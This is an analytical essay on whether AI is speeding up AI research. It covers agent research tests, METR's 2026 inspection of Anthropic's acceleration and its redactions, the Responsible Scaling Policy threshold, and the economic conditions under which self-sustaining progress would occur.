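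TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer. Models were shown 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the study measured how often they preferred the same one as experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper estimates that people agree with each other 77% of the time. Because the standard is expert opinion, a model that spotted good ideas the experts had missed would score lower.

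### Whole research projects

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which Claude agents ran a safety research project on whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring rule. The agents came up with hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared findings with one another.

The score compares the strong model after training with two limits. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. The result is the share of the gap that the method recovers:

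(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week, and the agents recovered 97%. For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the researchers' method would score 64.6% and the agents' method 79.4%.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a 40-hour week, and used about $18,000 of computing power. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an agent is better than a person hour for hour. That might not matter to a company, since it can run many agents at once. More seriously, the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

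Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the scoring rule. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The researchers who wrote those papers phrased the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

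Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to run the model, and separate GPU credits. It handled nearly all the engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote complete papers. But it made no substantial progress on either question. The researchers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with good ideas, some similar to the authors' own, and gave up on them too early. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other agent tested a few signals on small datasets, found they didn't work, and wrote a paper concluding that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

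Criticism from another AI didn't help the agents much. They could ask it to review their drafts, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research.

This could mean that AI is already better at judging research than at doing it, in which case companies could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

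The study's results call for caution because it covers only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. It also didn't test how people would do on the same questions in six days. The original research had taken months, so the study shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, not that they did worse than people would have in the same time. However, the agents stopped with money left, which makes it less likely that a shortage of resources was the main problem.

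In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for one side of the debate about self-improving AI. To guard against bias, the team included people who disagreed with them and asked 12 collaborators for predictions in advance. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of writing a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which proved too pessimistic.

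Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex, with the same time and budget. The newer model failed in nearly all the same ways, so the problem was probably not specific to Claude or the software around it. They planned further tests with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. A repeat is worthwhile because the best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than either model in the study, and on TasteVal the newer Opus 5.5 had nearly three times the compute multiplier of Opus 4.8. However, TasteVal gives the model a score to aim for, which the agents in this study lacked.

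### From a good result to faster progress

A single improvement made by an agent raises the level of performance, but the rate of progress rises only if the agent keeps finding improvements faster than people would have. METR asks why an agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 can't simply be run twice for twice the gain. It proposes that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and quickly use up the ones within reach, so a second run adds little. A person is slower at first but can go on to harder ideas.

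A hypothetical company makes 60 points of progress a year from new methods and 40 from tuning them, and its researchers split their time 60/40 between the two. AI agents then learn to do a year's tuning in a month. They can't repeat this 12 times a year, because each new method needs only a limited amount of tuning. If the researchers spend no more time on new methods than before, the company still gains 100 points a year, but gets some of them sooner.

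The company does better if its researchers stop tuning and spend all their time on new methods. They might then produce 1.67 times as many methods, which would create 1.67 times as much tuning for the agents. The yearly gain would rise to 167 points. By Amdahl's law, faster agents would add almost nothing to this. The gain would be smaller if the new methods needed more computing power than the company had, or if extra research time had diminishing returns.

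Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which are research tasks with a clear score, from broad capabilities, which are everything else. AI could get very good at making training cheaper, and so speed up the next round of the same work, while improving slowly at most jobs people would pay it to do. A "lack of taste" in AI agents could also break this feedback, because research would still depend on scarce human researchers even if agents were plentiful.

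The disagreement is about how much of AI development resembles TasteVal and how much resembles the two unpublished papers. Anthropic thinks most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, which would suit agents. AI as Normal Technology expects agents to bring quick gains in efficiency, where success is easy to check, but doubts that this will lead to explosive progress. It also warns that new bottlenecks may appear once the present ones ease. For example, few people saw how much companies would need good practice environments for reinforcement learning until companies began to rely on them. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

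None of the tests of autonomous agents covers the way companies mostly work, with people directing agents and discarding the agents' bad ideas. A person and an agent together may do better than either alone, or worse, as developers did in METR's 2025 study. METR would like to compare researchers with and without AI on the same optimisation problem, at a range of budgets, but thinks this experiment would be hard to organise.

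## METR's inspection of Anthropic in 2026

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal data to study how fast people and AI together were improving models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is accelerating AI progress. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

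### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to hold progress back soon. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, headcount, code counts, spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees and met often with the two researchers who knew most about measuring the company's acceleration.

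Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. To assess their abilities, METR relied on Anthropic's own scores, along with some sample tasks and graded answers.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. It says the public version makes readers rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

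Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. He also argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for keeping research methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding results that reveal no method, such as how much of the speed-up each kind of evidence pointed to.

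METR has some independence from the companies it studies. Donations fund it and it takes no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though companies give it access to models. Its staff also had no obvious wish to find a large effect. They had thought a sharp acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After reading the report, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong.

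A separate arrangement may make later findings easier to check. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR still cannot see customer data or model architecture.

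### How METR measured the speed-up

METR's main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd thinks AECI probably includes more coding and more multi-step tool use than Epoch's index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers possible errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. It also assumes one particular distribution of task difficulty. Other distributions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. The choice of distribution matters because placing the hardest tasks further apart on the scale makes the newest models' gains look larger. METR also tried other statistical methods and left out some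 benchmarks and models, and Rodriguez reports that almost every version still showed progress at around twice the old pace. The estimate therefore depends more on how the scale is built than on which data are included.

METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement draws partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of the public frontier to April 2024. Almost all of METR's baseline period falls after that date, so a doubling would be in addition to the earlier acceleration.

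### What the unreleased models add

A single jump could have produced the same rise among Anthropic's public models alone. Claude Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier Claude models, and its successors might have kept improving at the old rate from that higher level. METR needed scores from later models to tell a jump from a lasting change. Anthropic supplied scores for three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. It had finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express. METR could place them on the same timeline as the public models by the date when most Anthropic employees got access to each.

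The table uses invented numbers to show why the later models are informative. The old trend is 10 points a year, and the jump is 4.5 points after six months.

| Months after October 2025 | Gain on the old trend | Gain on a line 1.9 times as steep | Gain with one jump, then the old slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 14.3 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 14.5 |

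The steeper line and the jump give the same score after six months, but they differ by 2.3 points after nine months and 4.5 after a year. An analyst without scores for models from the last few months could not choose between them.

The unreleased models scored well enough to raise the estimated speed-up. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The newer models make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, but they all came within about three months of one another, a short time to establish a new trend.

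The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a mixture of a one-off jump and faster progress. He argued that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and that after allowing for this, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In the invented example, a jump of 5 points and a slope of 14 points a year would also produce a gain of 19 points after a year, but scores would then rise by 14 points a year instead of 19.

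Rodriguez calls this a fair point about the scores and reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who said the scores were only the part of the analysis that Anthropic had left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is a good reason not to treat 1.4 as a correction of METR's overall estimate, but outsiders still cannot decide between 1.4 and 2 because the evidence that favours 2 is redacted.

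A low baseline could also exaggerate the speed-up. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. On Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic improved more slowly than OpenAI and Google up to late 2025. Multiplying Anthropic's earlier rate by 1.9 gives a pace only 1.7 times OpenAI's earlier rate and 1.5 times Google's. These figures mix two indices, so they show only roughly how much the baseline matters.

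The speed-up also looked smaller when METR compared Anthropic with other companies instead of with Anthropic's own past. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its models might have been less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models were. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but Rodriguez reports that he ended up convinced.

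### Which causes METR ruled out

METR is most confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, a conclusion it based on Anthropic's figures for the compute used in many parts of training. Anthropic's compute use grew each year both before and after October 2025. This finding does not by itself answer Ord, because a company whose compute grows steadily can still devote an unusually large share of it to one model.

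Hiring is harder to dismiss as a cause of the speed-up. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, Brinsa reports. Anthropic's headcount grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year between the end of 2024 and September 2026, but staff numbers at frontier companies had already been growing about that fast. If Anthropic's had too, hiring would explain the bend only if research hiring in particular had sped up or the new staff were unusually productive. The public company-wide figures can't settle this. METR had data on headcount and on which people were behind particular advances.

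New data or a research breakthrough could have sped up progress in late 2025, and METR thought that causes other than AI probably did play a large role then. However, Rodriguez reports that neither these advances nor a hiring spree could explain why the faster pace lasted. The gains from any one advance tend to fade, so Anthropic would have needed a series of them, arriving more often than before, to sustain that pace for a year. AI assistance could have made advances more frequent, but so could a larger or better research staff.

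METR's evidence that AI speeds up research includes testimony from Anthropic's researchers. One said they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try many more. Another said that some promising directions came entirely from being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". These accounts show how AI could speed up research but not by how much, because a researcher who tries ten times as many ideas may be trying worse ones.

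The timing also offers some support. The scores began to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. But a model that appears in October is the product of months of earlier research, so its new ability cannot have started the faster rise, though it could have helped sustain it. This fits METR's view that other causes were important at first and that AI's contribution grew later. It also fits Anthropic's finding in April that its models had not significantly helped with the advances it could identify behind the speed-up leading to Mythos Preview.

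### What "80%" means

Overall, METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the figure. Brinsa describes it as AI's share of the increase in speed rather than of all progress. For example, if Anthropic was moving at 2 times its old pace, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase of 1, and other causes for 0.2. Without the additional help from AI, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would have raised it from 1.2 to 2, a factor of 1.67.

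For an overall speed-up of m and an AI share of s, the pace without AI's additional help is

1 + (1 − s) × (m − 1).

The table applies this formula to METR's central estimate, both ends of its range, and Ord's alternative. The last column shows how much AI would contribute if it caused only half of the increase.

| Pace compared with the old rate | Pace without AI's additional help, at 80% | Factor due to AI, at 80% | Factor due to AI, at 50% |
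|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 2.14 | 1.50 |

AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.1 to 2.1 times as fast, depending on the row and column. Every value is above 1, which supports the causal claim, but the smallest speedup would have little practical effect over a single year.

If the causes of faster progress reinforce one another, there may be no exact share of the increase for each. Suppose hiring alone would make progress 1.25 times as fast, AI alone would make it 1.6 times as fast, and both together make it 1.25 × 1.6 = 2 times as fast. Counting hiring first attributes 25% of the increase to hiring and 75% to AI. Counting AI first leaves 40% for hiring and attributes 60% to AI. AI's share therefore depends on which cause is counted first, even if everyone agrees on what each would do alone. The 80% figure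 is better read as a judgement that AI was the main cause by October than as a measurement.

### Twelvefold estimates and supervised agents

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work than METR gave for the company. In Slack polls, employees used emoji reactions to rate how much their most capable internal model had helped them. The average answer in October was about 12 times, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not translate directly into company-wide gains.

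Even if the 12-fold productivity gain reported in the polls is correct, it could fit METR's estimate, depending on how productivity converts into progress. Under Anthropic's April estimate that a 40-fold productivity gain doubles the pace of progress, a 12-fold gain makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, close to the 1.67 implied by METR's central figures. Under Redwood Research's formula, which gives researchers' time more weight, the same gain makes progress almost 3 times as fast, and a 3.5-fold gain would be enough to reach 1.67. The polls therefore can't confirm METR's estimate, because they fit it under only one of the two conversions.

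METR heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. Staff described early signs of more autonomous work in several parts of model training. Early in 2026, Claude was doing almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish. By August it was doing about a quarter, though people still supervised it, according to company figures reported by Rodriguez.

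Automating a quarter of the work is not enough to explain a 1.67-fold speed-up. If that work had previously taken a quarter of researchers' time and now took none, they could do about 1.33 times as much work (1 / 0.75), and progress would speed up by less than that. Most of the speed-up would have to come from AI's help with the other three-quarters, or from experiments that nobody would have run without AI. This agrees with what staff told METR. McCandlish also understood METR to have concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

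### How far the finding reaches

AECI measures performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so METR limited its central conclusion to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models could have started improving twice as fast on graded coding problems while their judgement about what to study kept improving at the old pace. METR is more uncertain about how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer work.

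METR also found reasons why the index might understate progress. AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects on the real world, and some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months. Growth in scores on mathematics tests had not sped up much, even while AI was solving some of the most famous open problems in the subject. This example shows that an index can miss important gains, but it provides little evidence about management, planning or the choice of research problems, because mathematical proofs, too, can be checked by people or computers.

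METR inspected only Anthropic, so its estimate of AI's share applies only to that company. OpenAI's best public model reached about the same ECI score as Anthropic's in November 2026, so rapid recent gains are not unique to Anthropic, but OpenAI may have sped up for other reasons. Public data offer some support for METR's measurement. Claude Fable 5.2, released 11 days after the inspection ended, raised the ECI record to a level that implied progress since June had been nearly twice as fast as before. If it was one of the unreleased models METR had already counted, though, its score confirms the measurement on a second index but is not a new data point.

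Most of the METR staff who worked on the project accepted the estimate of about 2, but the team had internal disagreements and remained very uncertain. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". His agreement shows that the company does not dispute the direction of the effect, but it does not independently confirm the size, since he was judging from the same internal data.

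METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the inspection.

### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

The size of the speed-up has consequences for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing risks from more capable models, contains a threshold for automated research. One way to meet it is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the conditions for the doubling:

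- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline pace.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. Its own later tests of the model helped persuade it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report depended substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's internal monitoring for signs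 of acceleration.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up progress "by less than a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative for the public, and KSL quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

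The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. After the main report came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

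Whether METR's October estimate meets the threshold depends on the baseline. The policy compares current progress both with the fastest extended progress that Anthropic achieved without significant help from AI and with the progress it would expect now without such help. METR's central estimate is that progress is about twice as fast as the old rate. But if progress without such help would now be 1.2 times the old rate, AI has made it only 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Meeting the threshold would then require 2.4 times the old rate, which is within METR's range but above its central estimate.

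Anthropic changed its position within weeks. In the first version of its filing to sell shares to the public, on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

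Using expectations makes sense if the aim is to act in time. If a company needs nine months to confirm a speed-up from scores and six months to strengthen its security, and it waits for confirmation before starting, its defences will be ready 15 months after the speed-up began. But outsiders can check a forecast less easily than a measured trend, and Anthropic redacted METR's account of its forecasts for future models. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

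Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond at this point by recording critical activity in AI development and using AI to watch for dangerous behavior by both staff and AI systems. It also plans security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. In the November filing, it said only that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against the policy. The company had not done so by 12 November. If the analysis forecasts the pace of progress for named future models, outsiders will be able to compare the forecasts with the models' scores when the models appear.

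## Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic was adding staff and computing power at the same time. Some sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee. Self-sustaining feedback would keep progress accelerating even if staff and computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues expressed this as a condition on three numbers. They roughly estimate that the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be, but the estimate's inputs are uncertain enough that the feedback could already be strong enough or several times too weak.

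### The condition

The feedback runs in a circle. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to a company's research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Each link has a strength:

- r, the return to research, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%.
- c is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale.
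- u is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra ECI point, so 0.1 means about 10%.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × u × c > 1.

To see why, suppose a company improves its algorithmic efficiency by 1% and keeps its staff and computing power fixed. If the product is 0.56, the better models add enough research effort to produce a further 0.56% improvement, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on. The table shows these successive gains for three values of the product.

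| r × u × c | Original gain | First echo | Second echo | Third echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1% | 0.56% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.18 | 1% | 1.18% | 1.39% | 1.64% |

If the ratio of each follow-on gain to the one before it is below 1, the gains shrink until they are negligible. At a ratio of 0.56, an initial 1% gain leads to follow-on gains totaling about 1.3%, so the company ends up with 2.3 times the original gain and then stops benefiting from it. If the ratio is above 1, each follow-on gain is bigger than the last.

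The return to research already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Let λ be the percentage rise in the flow of new improvements from 1% more effort, and φ the percentage rise from having algorithms that are already 1% better. Progress accelerates if

φ + λ × u × c > 1.

If φ is below 1, we can subtract φ from both sides and divide by 1 − φ to get the first condition, with r = λ/(1 − φ). This form is useful because r is easier to measure than λ and φ separately. When algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. For example, r is 1 if a company has to triple its effort each year to triple its efficiency, and 0.5 if it has to increase its effort ninefold.

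### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow about threefold a year. They calculate growth in research effort by averaging the growth of staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI agents, weighted by company spending on each. They set c at 6.5 based on the relation between models' ECI scores and the computing power used to train them. This assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling the computing power used to train it.

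With these values, u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

To estimate how much each point adds to productivity, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them 4 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The product is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

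The arithmetic is correct. The 15% and 9% are continuous growth rates, and as ordinary percentage increases they would be 17% and 9%, which doesn't change the conclusion. But the comparison mixes two models, because the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point was less than 9%.

Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was 2-fold, each point added about 4% and the product falls to 0.28. Even the 12-fold gain from Anthropic's staff polls in October 2026 would give a product of only about 0.5, because by then the company's best public model was about 32 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

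### How fast algorithms are improving

The verdict is more sensitive to how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, and covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated growth of 3.5-fold a year for the whole of model development, and in 2026 Ho estimated tenfold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that pretraining efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year for models at the frontier's scale but only 1.5-fold for small ones. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, which is within the range of these estimates.

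The table repeats the calibration for each estimate, with research effort still tripling every year. The last two columns show the product r × u × c.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Gain in effort needed per ECI point | Product if AI made staff 4 times as productive | Product if 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
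| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 4-fold productivity gain would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But that rate doesn't fit well with the other inputs. If c is 6.5, it adds 15 ECI points a year, and training compute growing fourfold a year adds another 9. The total is 24 points a year, but the ECI rose by about 14 a year between late 2024 and mid-2026. A threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would give a total of 16, which is much closer.

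An analyst could reconcile tenfold growth with 14 points a year by reducing c to about 3.8. With a 4-fold productivity gain, the product would then be 0.69, and the conclusion would return to the earlier one. Tenfold growth could still be right if training compute has grown much more slowly since 2024 than before, but there is little public data on that.

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose such agents account for 5% of a company's research spending and their use grows 100-fold in a year, while all other research inputs triple. Research effort then grows about 3.6-fold, the return to research falls to 0.86, and each ECI point has to add 18%.

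### How much capability adds to research

In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. Staff productivity gains probably overstate this effect, because research also needs computing power. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If their work accounts for a third of research effort, a 4-fold productivity gain raises effort only 1.6-fold, and the product drops from 0.56 to 0.19.

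A different approach starts from the cost of AI agents. Past studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running a weaker one for longer suggest that one extra ECI point is worth running 15% to 30% more agents. How much this adds to research effort depends on how much of the research budget goes on agents:

u = γ × s,

where γ is between 0.15 and 0.3 and s is the agents' share of spending. At the upper value, agents would have to take about half the research budget to reach the 15% threshold. At the lower value, even the whole budget would fall just short. No company publishes this share, but it may no longer be small, since by April 2026 the value of Anthropic's internal Claude use had passed its spending on staff. The estimates of γ are much older, and come partly from a 2023 study of far weaker models.

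Both methods could also miss a recent increase. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and AI probably helped much more towards the end. If the first eight points made researchers 1.1 times as productive and the next eight made them another 3.6 times as productive, the average would still be 9% a point, but the second half would average 16%, just over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

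METR's inspection allows a rough check that doesn't depend on surveys. Its central figures imply that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.67 times as fast by October 2026. If two-thirds of progress comes from research, as Redwood Research assumes, research must have doubled in speed. Anthropic's best public score rose by 24 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. A doubling over that range means research sped up by about 3% per point, which gives a product of 0.19.

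That is probably too low, because a company that speeds up also uses up its easy ideas sooner. If the pace rose evenly over the year and r is 1, Anthropic would have needed about 3.5 times the effort to double its speed, which raises the product to about a third. This calculation combines figures from several sources, but it suggests that AI could have doubled the speed of research at Anthropic without the feedback being close to self-sustaining.

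### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found that steady progress took ever more research. Cunningham and colleagues report similar results from studies of software and AI algorithms. This means better algorithms can't accelerate progress without AI's help or more researchers. It doesn't show that AI's help would be too little, because the return to research already accounts for the growing difficulty.

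Newer evidence casts doubt on the general pattern. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes Fort and coauthors' study of American firms over more than four decades. They found that firms were getting at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before, and were about as good at turning those ideas into growth. But they counted patents across the whole economy, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI.

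Noah Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI itself are probably getting harder to find. They also showed that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. A company can still speed up while paying more for each step if AI adds research effort quickly enough.

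The return to research would matter even more if AI took over all the work, because doubling the efficiency of the algorithms would let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test, which is whether algorithms have historically improved faster than research inputs have grown, or equivalently whether r is above 1. In the table of estimates above, 2.5-fold growth fails this test and 3.5-fold growth passes it, so full automation would not guarantee an acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from the evidence then available that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automated research.

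### Computing power and data

AI can supply more thinking, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. How much this need limits them depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when replacement is easier. The table shows how much research effort rises when thinking increases and computing power stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

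| Elasticity of substitution | 2 times the thinking | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to replace compute) | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 (hard to replace compute) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

In the bottom row, research effort can at most double, however much AI thinks. The feedback would work normally at first and then fade. A 1% increase in thinking would initially raise effort by 0.5%, but by only 0.09% once thinking had grown tenfold.

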